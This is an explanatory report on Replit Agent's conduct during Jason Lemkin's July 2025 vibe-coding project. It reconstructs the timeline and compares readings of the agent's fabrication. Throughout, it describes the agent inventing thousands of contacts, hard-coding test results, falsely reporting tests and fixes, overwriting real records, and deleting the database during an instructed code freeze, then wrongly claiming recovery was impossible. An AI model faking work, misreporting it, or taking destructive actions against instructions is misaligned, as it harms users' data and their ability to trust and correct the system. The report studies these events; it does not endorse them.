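# Fabricated User Records and Test Reports Before the July 2025 Replit Database Deletion

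## The project, the tool and the public log

Replit Agent writes, runs and tests software from instructions in plain English. Replit, a company in Foster City, California, sells it to people who want an app and may not know how to program. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin spent nine days building a web app with it, posting about the project on X as he went. On 18 July he announced that the agent had deleted the app's database, and the technology press covered the story.

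Lemkin's complaints had started earlier. On 17 July, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he wrote that the agent had been deceptive all day, "covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports", and that worst of all it had lied about a unit test, a small program that checks one part of the code. Gil reports in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that the agent was adding invented people to the app as early as the fourth day. Lemkin gave the figure of about 4,000 invented people in a video on LinkedIn, and The Register reported it after the deletion in *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025).

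The deletion happened during what Lemkin called a "code and action freeze", an instruction to the agent to change nothing. According to the agent's chat messages, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the deletion wiped records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The agent also wrote that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin then restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began giving apps separate databases for development and live use.

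### Lemkin and his app

Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people starting software companies. He also leads seed investing, meaning a start-up's earliest outside money, at the venture capital firm SaaStr Fund. *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025), a day-by-day account of the X posts on a security company's blog, describes him as a self-admitted non-coder. Fortune (2025) called the project "a software engineer's experiment", which appears to be a mistake, because the point of the project was to do without an engineer.

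In vibe coding, a person tells an AI what the software should do and accepts the code without writing it or reading it closely. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who coined the term, thought the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects", but Lemkin's stated goal was to get from an idea to a commercial-grade app inside Replit, "without a developer or any other tools" (his blog, reprinted in JikGuard's *Bad vibes*, 2025). He gave himself about 30 days and put the odds of finishing at 50-50.

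Lemkin first spent a few hours building a rough copy of Cluely, an existing AI product. In a post on SaaStr's blog, which The Register dates to 12 July, he described his second, larger project as a product people would pay for. He estimated that he was 5 to 10 per cent of the way there after two and a half days and $200. He doubted that anyone could vibe code the thousands of workflows inside a mature business product, or make them secure. But he did not doubt the agent's word on its own work, and listed among the tool's attractions that "Replit QA's it itself", at least partly. QA, or quality assurance, means checking software for faults.

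The app was meant to match start-up founders with vice-presidents they might hire or meet, drawing on SaaStr's contacts, as Lemkin later recalled in SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*. Fast Company, in a passage that the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reproduces, described it more simply as a front end for a database of business contacts. The app applied a matching algorithm to a list of real executives and companies. Lemkin later judged the algorithm too complex to debug, and he wrote on SaaStr that he never finished the project.

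Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) quotes Lemkin as saying he spent 80 hours vibe coding in one week, and SaaStr later put the total at over 100. Three and a half days in, his extra charges stood at $607.70 on top of a $25 monthly plan, and he had spent over $200 more on a single day. He expected to reach $8,000 a month and said he wasn't even mad about it. Replit admitted that it had overcharged about 6 per cent of its paying users for about six hours on 11 July, and promised them refunds or credits. Lemkin was building that day, but nobody has shown that the error affected his account.

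### What the agent does with an instruction

Replit's agent used two Anthropic language models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, during Lemkin's project, according to The Stack. A language model only produces text in response to text. The agent combines the models with Replit's software, which sends a model the user's message, earlier conversation and the project's files, then carries out the commands the model writes in reply.

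Suppose a user asks for a page where visitors can search the contacts by industry. The model writes a plan, then writes changes to the app's files, which Replit's software saves. Next, it issues commands, such as installing a package of ready-made code, restarting the app, or adding a column or some rows to the database. The output of each command, including any error messages, goes back to the model as text, and the model uses it to choose the next command. One request can therefore lead to many steps without further input from the user. The agent may then run tests. Finally, it writes the user a message about what it has built and whether it works.

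According to Real Python, a programming tutorial site, the agent can now change code, manage packages, update databases and undo edits, among other things. Replit's guide also lists planning, explaining and debugging. In July 2025 the agent had no chat-only mode, and SaaStr later complained that users could not talk through an idea without risking that the agent would start changing live code.

The closing message is the step that matters most for Lemkin's complaints. The model writes this description of the tests, and a user who wants the test output itself has to look for it. Replit also saves snapshots of the project at milestones. According to its current documentation, AI also writes each snapshot's label, a summary of what the agent accomplished, so the user sees the project's history largely in the agent's words too.

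A programmer can check those words by reading the code. Replit does not expect this of its customers. It tells newcomers that they need not be developers and that their role is closer to that of a product lead, who decides what should exist and whether the result is good enough. Many of its customers are not developers. A former Replit manager told Asplund, in *Product & Engineering leader at Replit on churn & retention in vibe coding*, that the user base had moved from students and teachers with technical skills towards business people without them.

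A user who relies on the agent's messages and the app's screens has little chance of detecting fabrication. A contacts page looks the same whether its names came from SaaStr's files or from the model, and a match score of 87 looks the same whether the code calculated it or someone typed it in. By 12 July Lemkin was spending about 80 per cent of his time on checking, but he did it by clicking through the app, which is a good way to find broken buttons but a poor way to spot plausible records of people who don't exist. In his later guide, he listed trusting the agent's claims that features were "working perfectly" among his main mistakes.

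### Invented data and tests in ordinary programming

Programmers often use placeholder data, such as a few obviously fake customers on a page that has no real ones to list yet. By convention, they label it or make it too silly to be mistaken for real data, and they remove it before launch. A fabricated record is an entry for a person or company that does not exist, put where a real entry should be and presented as real. The text of an entry may not show which kind it is, so one also needs to know where it was placed and what the agent told the user about it.

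Unit tests can mislead in a similar way. A unit test calls one piece of the code with an input whose right answer the programmer already knows, and compares the result with that answer. For Lemkin's app, a test might give the matching function two invented profiles and expect a score of 80. It is normal to invent the profiles and to write the expected score into the test. It is cheating to write the 80 into the function as well, so that it returns 80 without comparing the profiles. Programmers call this a hard-coded result. The test then passes, and a report that it passed is accurate but misleading. An agent can also simply report that a test passed when it failed or never ran.

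### One database for building and for live use

A database holds an app's records in tables, apart from the code. Professional teams normally keep at least a development database, filled with sample data, where they can try and break things, and a production database, which the live app uses. Until Replit changed this, its apps had "used a single database for both development and live customer data", according to its announcement of the change, reprinted by the aggregator PulseAugur.

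SaaStr wrote that it never imagined the preview and development databases would be the same. When people asked Lemkin why he had given the agent access to production data, he answered that he had not given it permission "or ever know it had permission". The agent had set up the database itself. Neon, the company that supplied Replit's databases, explained that the agent creates a database when a user's app needs to store data.

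Most coverage reasonably treats the shared database as the cause of the deletion, but it also made the fabrication more harmful. With separate databases, made-up people that an agent added while chasing a bug would land among other sample data, and at worst the preview would be confusing. In Lemkin's project, they went into the database that held his real executives' records, and Gil reports that the agent was overwriting real entries with fake ones. It is debatable how much "production" meant for an unfinished app, and The Stack considered the word rather grand for a quickly built pet project. The contacts were real, however, and JikGuard says SaaStr had spent months curating them. Replit says the agent now cannot modify the production database.

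A code freeze is an instruction that nobody may change the code or data for a time. In a software company, whoever runs the code repository can enforce a freeze by turning off everyone's permission to change the code. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in the chat, which Tom's Hardware quotes as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", so it depended on the model following it. SaaStr concluded that nobody could enforce a true freeze on Replit.

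A rollback returns an app to an earlier saved state, which Replit calls a checkpoint. According to Replit's July 2025 documentation, as The Stack quotes it, a rollback discarded every later change, including those to the database. By default, a rollback now leaves the database unchanged. Neon typically kept the history of the data for up to seven days, and Replit could restore the data to any point in that period. So ways to recover the data existed, and Replit had described them publicly, when the agent told Lemkin there were none. A rollback also rewinds the agent's conversation. By that description, rolling back to a point before the user scolded the agent for inventing data would remove the scolding from the conversation.

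### The log as a source

Nearly everything public about the fabrication comes from Lemkin's dated posts on X, which make up the log, and from his blog and the LinkedIn video. Some posts describe an event, such as a page that stopped working, and others give his judgment of one, such as that the agent was "lying". Many include screenshots of the chat, some showing the agent's admissions, the messages in which it stated, when challenged, that it had deceived him or broken an instruction. Reporters described the screenshots cautiously. The Register wrote that they appeared to be output from Replit, and TechTarget that they appeared to come from his chat with the agent.

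The Stack noted that Lemkin did not post his precise prompts or the full sequence of events. The log also lacks the code, the test output and the contents of the database on any given day. It shows that on a certain date Lemkin said the agent had invented people, but not what he had asked for just before, what the invented rows looked like, or whether the agent had mentioned them in a message he skimmed. Doubts about how complete the log is contribute to the competing interpretations of what happened.

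Sources also differ on the log's dates. TechTarget counts 13 July as Day 4 and 17 July as Day 8, which makes 10 July Day 1 and 18 July Day 9. Rebholz also starts on 10 July, but Gil has the posts begin on 11 July and puts the deletion on Day 8. The Register places the complaint about fake data and the unit test a day later than TechTarget does. Calendar dates are safer than day numbers, but they can still be off by a day.

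Lemkin's log is more credible because he wrote it as things happened and was not building a case against Replit. In the same week as his complaints, he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. After the deletion, he told Fortune that the project had been "good, important steps on a journey", and he kept using the product. A fuller record of the sessions existed at the time, since Replit's checkpoints store the conversation along with the code and the data. Masad promised a postmortem to establish exactly what happened.

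## What the log records from 10 to 17 July 2025

Lemkin complained on four of the five days from 13 to 17 July that the agent was making things up. Most coverage paraphrases these complaints. Rebholz quotes a few words from some of the posts, and Gil summarizes the same posts in a couple of paragraphs. Lemkin's own sentences are easier to find for 16 and 17 July, in a blog post and the X post that most outlets quoted. He also discussed the fabrication on a podcast and in a LinkedIn video.

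### 10 to 14 July

The Rebholz log starts on Thursday 10 July, and nobody reports invented data for the first three days. In his SaaStr blog post of 12 July, *Vibe Coding Is the Future*, Lemkin made no complaint about the agent's honesty. He liked being able to go from a prompt to a live app "all in one seamless flow".

Lemkin's tone changed on Sunday 13 July. By Rebholz's account, the app stopped working and Lemkin kept fixing the same faults. The agent began adding fake people to the database, which Rebholz says was its way of getting past the faults, and it overwrote the database, in Lemkin's words, "without asking". Gil says that on what he calls day four, the agent was rewriting the app on its own initiative to fix bugs, producing fake reports, inventing people and overwriting real entries with fake ones. He adds that it had built "a parallel, fake algorithm to make the system appear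 functional".

The parallel algorithm could be the most serious item on that list, but it is one of the least documented. The app existed to match founders with executives, so the fake algorithm was presumably a second routine that returned plausible matches while the real one was broken. Gil doesn't explain how it worked, and Rebholz doesn't mention it. Programmers write similar stand-ins, called stubs, which return a fixed answer until the real code is ready. A stub becomes deceptive when the user thinks it is the finished code, but neither writer reports what the agent had told Lemkin about the algorithm.

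TechTarget, however, describes the posts from 13 July as a mixture of enthusiasm and "some frustrations", and says that serious problems began only on 17 July. Rebholz and Gil are more convincing because they agree on the invented people and the overwriting, and because Lemkin complained on a podcast released on the morning of 17 July about a weekend of lying and overwriting.

On Monday 14 July, according to Rebholz, Lemkin was cheerful again for a while, then noticed that the agent was "lying" by making up data again. He later said he was worried about it overwriting his code "again and again". Rebholz is the only source for this day and doesn't describe the data, so it could have been more invented people or something else, such as figures on a page.

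### 15 to 17 July

Rebholz reports that Lemkin began isolating each day's changes on Tuesday to lock in his progress, but doesn't explain how he did it. This was a reasonable defence against overwriting, because he could go back to the last version that worked, but it didn't protect against invented data. If the database already contained fake people on Monday night, a saved copy of Monday's work would contain them too. Rebholz reports no new fabrication for Tuesday.

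There are two very different accounts of Wednesday 16 July. One is Lemkin's SaaStr blog post, *How I learned to stop worrying and love the vibe coding bill*, which begins "Day 7 of vibe coding". Most of it is about money and how much he was enjoying himself. He listed the advantages of his method over hiring developers, including "Full control and understanding of every line", although he wasn't reading the code. He described the AI as a debugging partner that never gets tired. He didn't mention invented people, overwritten data or lying.

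Rebholz reports that on the same day Lemkin realised he was testing just to see what was broken. In this account, the agent admitted to serious errors, saying it had made up test results with hard-coded data instead of using the actual data the test needed. It also admitted to "being lazy and deceptive". Gil reports the same phrase on day 7 and adds that the agent apologised for doing something it had been "explicitly" told not to do. Neither writer says what that instruction was.

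The cheerful blog post is not evidence against Lemkin's earlier complaints. He seems to have written at least part of it in the morning, since it mentions what he had read "this morning", and the admission about the tests may have come later that day. This timing can't explain why he left out the events of 13 and 14 July. But the post was about his bill, and he complained about those events on the podcast the same week, so he evidently held both opinions.

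On Thursday 17 July, Lemkin published the post that most outlets quote, accusing the agent of lying all day and covering up bugs. Rebholz adds that Lemkin worried about whether his code freezes would hold and whether the agent would lie again, so he was already using freezes before the one during which he lost the database. The agent was still making things up after he woke up.

Tom's Hardware has the most detail on the rest of that day, which Lemkin labelled "Vibe Coding Day 8". He had concluded that he would have to work against some of the agent's habits, including "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data". He also had the agent write an email apologising for its behaviour, then complained that the email contained lies or half-truths. Tom's Hardware doesn't quote the email, so the article doesn't show which statements he objected to. At the end of the day he was still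 positive about using the agent for writing and brainstorming.

### Which day was which

Articles from four more outlets help sort out the conflicting dates: Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again*, Runtime's *The dark side of the AI coding boom*, California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* and SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), which embeds Lemkin's post about the deletion. The Register's dates come from its article *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025).

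| Lemkin's post | Earlier dating | Later dating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Day 7", on his addiction to Replit | 16 July (Futurism) | 17 July (The Register) |
| The agent was lying "all day" | 17 July (TechTarget, California Insider) | 18 July (The Register) |
| The deletion | Thursday evening, 17 July (Runtime); day 8 (Gil) | 18 July (SFist); day 9 (Tom's Hardware, Business Insider) |

If the day Lemkin labelled Day 7 was Wednesday 16 July, then Day 1 was Thursday 10 July, the date Rebholz and TechTarget give. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reproduces a passage in which Fast Company reports that he spent nine days with the agent. Counting from Day 1, those days ran from 10 to 18 July.

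The disagreement about the date of the deletion comes mostly from time zones. X gives every post a number that encodes when it was created. The post by Lemkin that FiddlerClamp linked to in *Replit AI deletes entire database during code freeze, then lies about it*, on the programmers' discussion site Hacker News, has the number 1946069562723897802. Dividing this by 4,194,304 (2 to the power of 22) and dropping the remainder gives 463,979,139,977, the number of milliseconds from the start of X's counter, at 01:42:54 UTC on 4 November 2010, to the post's creation. Lemkin's post was therefore created at 04:48 UTC on Friday 18 July 2025, which was 12:48 a.m. on Friday in New York and 9:48 p.m. on Thursday in California, where his fund has its office.

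The post was therefore made on 17 July, the eighth day, in California time and on 18 July, the ninth, in New York time. It may not have been Lemkin's first post about the loss. The Register places another post before the screenshots of the agent's confession. In that post, Lemkin wrote that there would be "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted his database since his last session.

Gil may also have counted from 11 July, his starting date, which makes Friday 18 July day 8. But that count puts his day 4 on 14 July and his day 7 on 17 July, each a day later than Rebholz dates the same events. It seems more likely that Gil copied Lemkin's labels. His three day numbers would then fall on 13, 16 and 17 July, which fits the other accounts, and only his starting date would be a day off.

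The Register's dates are later than the others, probably because whoever read the posts was in a time zone well ahead of California's. X shows times in the reader's own time zone, so a post sent from California after seven in the morning appears with the next day's date to a reader in Sydney, for example.

Runtime says that the fake data, the fake reports and the lie about the unit test came the day before Lemkin's Thursday evening posts, which would be Wednesday 16 July. TechTarget and California Insider date the complaint to Thursday. Time zones don't explain the difference, but both dates can be right if Lemkin wrote on Thursday about what the agent had done on Wednesday. This fits well with Rebholz, who dates the made-up test results to Wednesday. In that case the lie about the unit test and the hard-coded test results are probably one incident, which a list of daily events would count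 twice.

### The podcast and the 4,000 people

The figure of 4,000 comes from Lemkin's spoken remarks. He is a regular guest on 20VC, Harry Stebbings's venture capital podcast, and appeared that week with Rory O'Driscoll, a partner at the investment firm Scale. The episode page, 20VC's *Windsurf x Google x Cognition* (2025), is dated 17 July. 20VC (2025) posted the video on YouTube at 13:59 UTC that day, almost 15 hours before Lemkin's deletion post. Business Insider quoted him as saying in the episode, "No one in this database of 4,000 people existed."

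SaaStr's write-up of the episode leaves that sentence out but quotes Lemkin on the same subject. He said he had watched Replit overwrite his code "without asking me all weekend long", that it was lying to him, and that it "finally admitted it lied on purpose".

The episode's main topic indicates which weekend he meant. The three men discussed Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools. On Friday 11 July, it became public that Google had hired Windsurf's leading engineers and licensed its technology, and on Monday 14 July Cognition, another AI coding company, bought the rest of the business. The men talk about Cognition's purchase as complete, so they recorded the episode between that Monday and early Thursday. The previous weekend was 12 and 13 July, and Rebholz and Gil date the invented people and the overwriting to 13 July.

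Lemkin also said that he had spent $600 in six days. Counting from 10 July, the sixth day was Tuesday 15 July, so Tuesday is a fair guess for the recording, though Lemkin counted days loosely. In the SaaStr post about his bill, he was on Day 7 of vibe coding but three and a half days into his project, although he had already been two and a half days into it on 12 July. His remark about the agent's admission suggests a slightly later recording. If he meant the admission that Rebholz dates to Wednesday 16 July, the recording was made that day or later. Otherwise the agent must have made a similar admission earlier in the week, which is possible, since Lemkin was already calling it a liar on Monday.

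SaaStr's write-up needs some care as a source for his exact words. It gives two versions of his remark about people who claim they can build their own business software for $20 a month, one with the phrase "at the edge of fraud" and the other with "at the edge of misrepresentation". It also reports that he did 80 hours of vibe coding "this weekend", although a weekend has only 48 hours. In a list of the tool's limitations, it states in brackets that the AI "lied" and deleted his entire database.

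It is unclear what that last phrase refers to. The episode was online before Lemkin posted about the deletion, so he was almost certainly not describing the deletion. The write-up is undated, and its writer may have added the phrase after the news broke. The phrase could also refer to the weekend, when the agent overwrote real entries with fake ones, in which case Lemkin lost data from the database twice within a week. Only "lied" is in quotation marks, so the rest may not be Lemkin's wording. The phrase is too weak as evidence to support either explanation, though it bears on whether the invented people could have been a cover for the deletion.

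Lemkin makes much the same remarks in the LinkedIn video. Cybernews, in an article first published on 21 July, quotes him as saying that he had been vibe coding for 80 hours "last week", that Replit had lied to him "all weekend", and that it had finally admitted lying on purpose. The Register also draws on the video, quoting him as saying that AI safety felt "more visceral to me after a weekend of vibe hacking" and reporting his account of the 4,000-record database of fictional people.

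The video is probably an excerpt from the podcast. The wording is nearly identical, and 20VC's chapter list for the episode includes a segment, 29 minutes in, on OpenAI's decision to delay a model for safety reasons. A remark about AI safety becoming more visceral would fit there. If the video is an excerpt, its weekend is also 12 and 13 July, and the 4,000 figure has a single origin. An outlet citing the video would then not be independent confirmation of one citing the podcast.

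The 80 hours fit Cybernews's "last week" better than SaaStr's "this weekend", though not perfectly. They would average 20 hours a day from 10 to 13 July, but a little over 13 hours a day over six days, which is believable for someone who wrote that he had dropped "tons of other things" to spend time with Replit. The figure may also include the earlier prototype.

Lemkin says in the video that he told the agent eleven times in capital letters "not to do this", but the published quotations also leave it unclear what "this" meant. The Register prints the remark just after mentioning the fictional people, so a reader could easily take "this" to mean inventing them. Cybernews prints a version of the same remark after a sentence about the agent changing his code against his instructions. Inventing records after eleven explicit warnings against it would be worse than adding some sample data after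 being told to leave the code alone.

Lemkin gave the round figure of 4,000 invented people in conversation, and it doesn't match the size of the database he lost. The agent counted about 2,400 deleted entries, half of them executives and half companies, and described them as live data, so the 4,000 can't all have been among the executives it counted. Lemkin may have removed the invented people between the weekend and Thursday, or they may have been in a separate table that the agent didn't count. He may also have been describing the database at a point over the weekend when fake entries had replaced the real ones. This would fit his claim that "no one" in it existed, which can't have been true of the database as the agent described it on 17 July.

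### People, reports, tests and bugs

The 17 July post makes several accusations in one sentence. Some are better supported than others, but much of the coverage repeats them as if they were a single act of deception.

The evidence is strongest for the invented people. Rebholz and Gil both report them from the posts of 13 July, and Lemkin described them on the podcast a few days later, while he was still an enthusiastic customer. All of this evidence comes from Lemkin, but he made the complaint more than once, in different settings, and he could check it without being a programmer because he knew many of the real people who were supposed to be in the app. The word "users" in Cybernews's headline is probably wrong. The app was unfinished and built around a list of contacts, so the invented people were most likely entries in that list, not customers with accounts.

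Much less is known about the invented reports. Lemkin wrote "fake reports" on 17 July and Gil uses the same words for day four, but none of the accounts describes one. A report could be a page in the app, such as a summary of matches for a founder, in which case a fake one would be more invented data. It could also be a message in which the agent told Lemkin that a feature worked when it didn't, which is closer to what people usually mean by lying.

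Two statements about the tests probably concern the same incident. One is Rebholz's paraphrase of the agent's admission that it made up results with hard-coded data instead of the actual data, and the other is Lemkin's complaint that it was "lying about our unit test". Rebholz doesn't specify what was hard-coded. If Lemkin had asked for a test of the matching algorithm on his real executives, for example, the agent could have run the algorithm on a few sample profiles it had typed in, which would have been a real test but not the one he asked for. Or it could have typed in the match scores themselves, in which case it tested nothing. Rebholz's phrase "making up test results" suggests the second, but it rests on the agent's own account, which may not be reliable. The test file would settle the question, but Lemkin didn't post it.

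The accusation of hiding bugs concerns why the agent did the other three things it was accused of. Lemkin wrote that the agent was covering up bugs "by creating" the fake data and the fake reports. The app almost certainly had bugs, since it had stopped working on 13 July and he was still finding broken parts on the 16th. The evidence that the agent added the data in order to hide them is thinner. Rebholz describes the same act more mildly, as adding fake people to help it "resolve issues". Both descriptions could fit one event. If a page crashes whenever the contact list is empty, filling the list with made-up contacts would stop the crash but also hide the bug from Lemkin.

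## Four readings of the fabrication

Commentators disagree about whether the agent was hiding bugs from Lemkin or filling gaps in a way that happened to hide them. Lemkin held one view while he was building the app and a rather different one within a week of the deletion. Most of the engineers and analysts who commented saw no intent, and The Stack doubted that Lemkin had published enough to settle the matter. Nearly all of these commentators were explaining the deletion, so what their views imply about the invented people and test results sometimes has to be inferred.

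### Lemkin during the project: lying on purpose

While building the app, Lemkin thought that the agent was deliberately inventing data and test results to hide its bugs, and that it continued after he told it to stop. Cybernews quotes him as saying, "I never asked to do this, and it did it on its own."

The best argument for deliberate hiding is that the errors Lemkin complained about that week all made the app look more finished than it was. The invented people filled the database, and the parallel algorithm, as Gil put it in Gizmodo, made the system appear to work. A merely unreliable tool should sometimes report that a working feature is broken, but Lemkin mentioned nothing like that before the deletion. Afterwards, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. That error made the agent's own conduct look worse, so an agent trying to hide its mistakes would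 have had little reason to invent it.

Lemkin could also point to repetition. He was still complaining about fake data on 17 July, four days after he first reported it, whereas people who make an honest mistake usually stop when someone points it out. He had given the agent one instruction eleven times in capital letters, although it isn't clear which one. He also had what he took to be a confession that the agent had "lied on purpose".

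That phrase could mean that the agent had the truth available when it wrote something false, which is plausible for the invented people. If the agent wrote the commands that added them, those commands were probably still in its conversation history, and a later message presenting the records as real contacts would have contradicted them. But the published accounts don't quote such a message. The phrase could also mean that the agent was trying to make Lemkin believe something false. This is harder to show, because the agent could have added the same rows as a crude fix for a crash.

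Some people outside the project also thought more than a malfunction was involved. The Cyber Express' *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025) quotes Kriti Goyal, a machine learning engineer, who said the incident "wasn't just a technical execution error", because the agent had also failed to follow instructions and to be truthful. TechTarget discussed the incident alongside an Anthropic report of 20 June 2025, which found that models would sometimes blackmail officials or leak sensitive information when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

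The Anthropic report makes deliberate deception by a model less far-fetched, but the comparison with Lemkin's app is loose. Anthropic's models misbehaved in situations that left them no other way to reach a goal, whereas Lemkin's agent could have told him that the page was still broken.

### Lemkin after the deletion: straining to satisfy

About a week after the episode in which he described the 4,000 invented people, Lemkin returned to 20VC and, according to SaaStr's write-up, now blamed the Claude models inside the agent more than Replit. He called Claude "a heat-seeking missile to make you happy" and said its main goals were solving problems and satisfying the user. He said Claude tries the first time someone asks for something, "begins to cheat" the second time, and makes things up the third. He advised users to start a new agent in a new window after three requests.

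Suppose Lemkin asked the agent to repair a page of matches between founders and executives. It would first look for the fault and change the code. If the page still failed and he asked again, it might type in some scores so the page had something to display. On the third request, it might add executives who would match well. This hypothetical sequence resembles Rebholz's account of 13 July, when Lemkin kept fixing the same faults and the agent started adding people. The rule also explains why fabrication would be worst in the parts of an app that are hardest to build. Lemkin later said the matching algorithm was the part he couldn't debug.

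In July, Lemkin had described the agent as protecting itself from discovery, but in this explanation he described it as unable to bear disappointing him. He told Fortune on 23 July that "All AI's 'lie'" and that this was as much a feature as a bug. He added that if he had known this earlier, the same things would have happened, but he would have challenged the agent's account of the deletion. In a post of 22 July, which SFist embeds, he wrote that AI agents "cannot be trusted, and that is by design". SaaStr's summary of the incident, in its post about Replit's next release, also puts "lied" in quotation marks.

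On the same podcast, he still said that an agent with database access will change things without telling the user, lie about why, and hide that it did so. It would also "use passive voice like it did with me", presumably to avoid saying who had made the change. He thought that developers knew this and shut an agent down when a quick test showed it was talking nonsense, but that business people didn't know how agents behave.

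Lemkin's wording became even looser over time. In his SaaStr guide to vibe coding, he calls agents goal-seeking systems that "lie about test results to avoid disappointing you". A later SaaStr article, evidently also his, calls the agent a "Pathological Liar (And That's Okay)", but says just below that it will "hallucinate every day". Engineers generally use "hallucinate" to mean producing something false as if it were true, without implying any wish to deceive. The same article describes agents that reported a fault as fixed when they had only commented out the broken code, so that the computer would skip it. This is similar to the hidden bugs of July 2025, but he now presents it as something to expect from a useful tool.

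The rule of three requests is probably best treated as a rule of thumb. SaaStr's write-up claims that Anthropic's papers document the behaviour, but doesn't name one. The guide also contains evidence against the rule. Lemkin recommends that beginners start by letting a platform build their dream app for 10 to 15 minutes, and warns that half the buttons won't work and most features "will have fake data". If agents invent data that early, a user doesn't have to ask three times to get it. Repeated requests may still make the problem worse, or lead an agent to put the fake data somewhere more harmful than a first draft.

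Lemkin may also have been too quick to blame Claude. The agent depended on Replit's own software too, and he couldn't tell from the chat whether Claude or that software had led to the invented people. He said the problem wasn't specific to any platform or vendor. Other people's complaints about coding agents support that in general, but they don't show how much Replit's design contributed in his case.

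### Engineers and analysts: plausible text without intent

Most of the specialists whom reporters consulted thought "lying" was the wrong word. Torsten Volk, an analyst at the research firm Enterprise Strategy Group, told TechTarget that a model doesn't know what it doesn't know and "just predicts what 'sounds right'", even when this makes no sense in the bigger picture. Kyler Middleton, principal software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, said such tools could be correct in very short, well-defined ways but weren't reliable programming partners. She described this as a problem with the technology across all models and vendors.

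If this reading is right, the agent didn't need a motive to invent people. A contacts app looks more finished with 4,000 plausible executives in it than with an empty table, and programming tasks often end with a report that the tests passed. The agent would have produced both the records and the report because they fitted the surrounding text, whether or not they were true.

The software engineer Goedecke develops this idea further in *Do not yell at the language model*, arguing that a model writes like the kind of person who would plausibly be speaking at that point in the conversation. The model's own earlier messages strongly influence which kind of person that is. A model that has called a user "bro" once will probably do it again. Similarly, a conversation full of visible mistakes makes more mistakes likely, because the text so far reads like the work of an incompetent assistant. Goedecke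 infers from Lemkin's constant use of "lying" that Lemkin had been pressing the agent on its mistakes until it said it had made everything up. Goedecke thinks such treatment makes a language model worse, though it might stop a human colleague from lying.

On this view, Lemkin contributed to the repetition that he took as a sign of bad faith. Goedecke and Lemkin would both expect an agent to get worse over a long session, and both advise starting again. Lemkin attributes the decline to the model's eagerness to satisfy, while Goedecke attributes it to the accumulated record of failure. Neither tested his explanation, and a single user's posts couldn't distinguish between the two explanations, because every repeated request follows a failure.

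The specialists also blamed the setup around the model. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research, told TechTarget that software development should never rely on AI guardrails alone, and that organisations could enforce controls professional developers already know. A Replit spokesperson told The Cyber Express that separating the development and production databases had previously "required manual configuration by the developer". Nobody had done this in Lemkin's project, so records the model carelessly invented could end up among real contacts.

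The weak point of this explanation is the step from "predicts text" to "no intent". Everything a language model does comes from predicting text, including the blackmail in Anthropic's tests, so the mechanism alone doesn't rule out behaviour that works like deception. The explanation is also a little too broad, since it would apply equally however many people the agent had invented. Volk and Middleton were giving general opinions about the technology, and TechTarget doesn't suggest that either had seen Lemkin's code.

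*Incident 1152* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, appears to give this explanation some support. The entry mentions the fabricated test results and fake data as well as the deletion. Under a scheme from MIT, it classifies the incident as a "lack of capability or robustness", with the AI as the main cause and the intent "unintentional", even though three of the five news reports attached to the entry mention lies or fibs in their headlines.

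But the entry states that a program assigned these labels, and it classified the whole incident, which the database dates to 18 July. The "intent" label also records only whether reports present the harm as an "expected or unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal". An agent that invented people to please its user, and polluted the user's database as a result, could also receive the label "unintentional". The classification therefore fits Lemkin's later view about as well as it fits Volk's.

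### What Replit said

Replit's public statements lean towards the engineers' explanation, but they concern the deletion and its aftermath rather than the fabrication. The Register asked the company for comment but had received none when it published. Masad's post of 20 July covered the deletion, the shared database and code freezes. He also wrote that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". That could explain why it gave Lemkin wrong information about rollbacks, but not why it invented executives.

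SFist reports that Replit used the word "hallucination" for the agent's false claim that nobody could restore the data. When The Cyber Express asked about hallucinations in general, the spokesperson called them "an ongoing battle" that involved improving prompts and giving models relevant, reliable context. The spokesperson said the key protection was sandboxing, which confines the AI to a development environment. Sandboxing would keep invented records away from live data, but it wouldn't stop an agent from inventing them or misreporting a test.

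None of these statements mentions the invented people, the fake reports or the unit test, so Replit neither confirmed nor disputed Lemkin's account of the earlier fabrication in those comments. Reporters were asking about the deletion, and the company had no reason to bring up a second embarrassing story. Masad's promised postmortem might have covered the fabrication.

Replit's comments on the project also need some caution. Its spokesperson said Lemkin had built and released a complete app within 10 days, but Lemkin wrote that he never finished it. Replit had a commercial interest in both parts of its account, since hallucination is a weakness its competitors share and its product is meant to produce finished apps.

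### The Stack: too little evidence and too much trust

The Stack was more doubtful about Lemkin than about the agent. It objected to the unpublished prompts, the grand word "production", and his belief in whatever the agent told him. It asked whether he was naive enough to think that scolding a language model gets results, gullible enough to take its output "as gospel" without reading the manual, or "trolling for engagement". It left these questions open, but in an aside it called the affair "a social media storm in a vibe-coded teacup".

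The most serious objection about the fabrication is that the prompts are missing. Lemkin wasn't a programmer and may not have known the usual terms for what he wanted. If he told the agent to fill the contacts page so that he could see how it would look, made-up contacts were a reasonable response. If he told it to make a failing test pass, an agent that typed in the expected answer followed his instruction literally but missed its purpose. Nothing Lemkin published rules out these possibilities, and they would make at least part of the alleged deception a misunderstanding.

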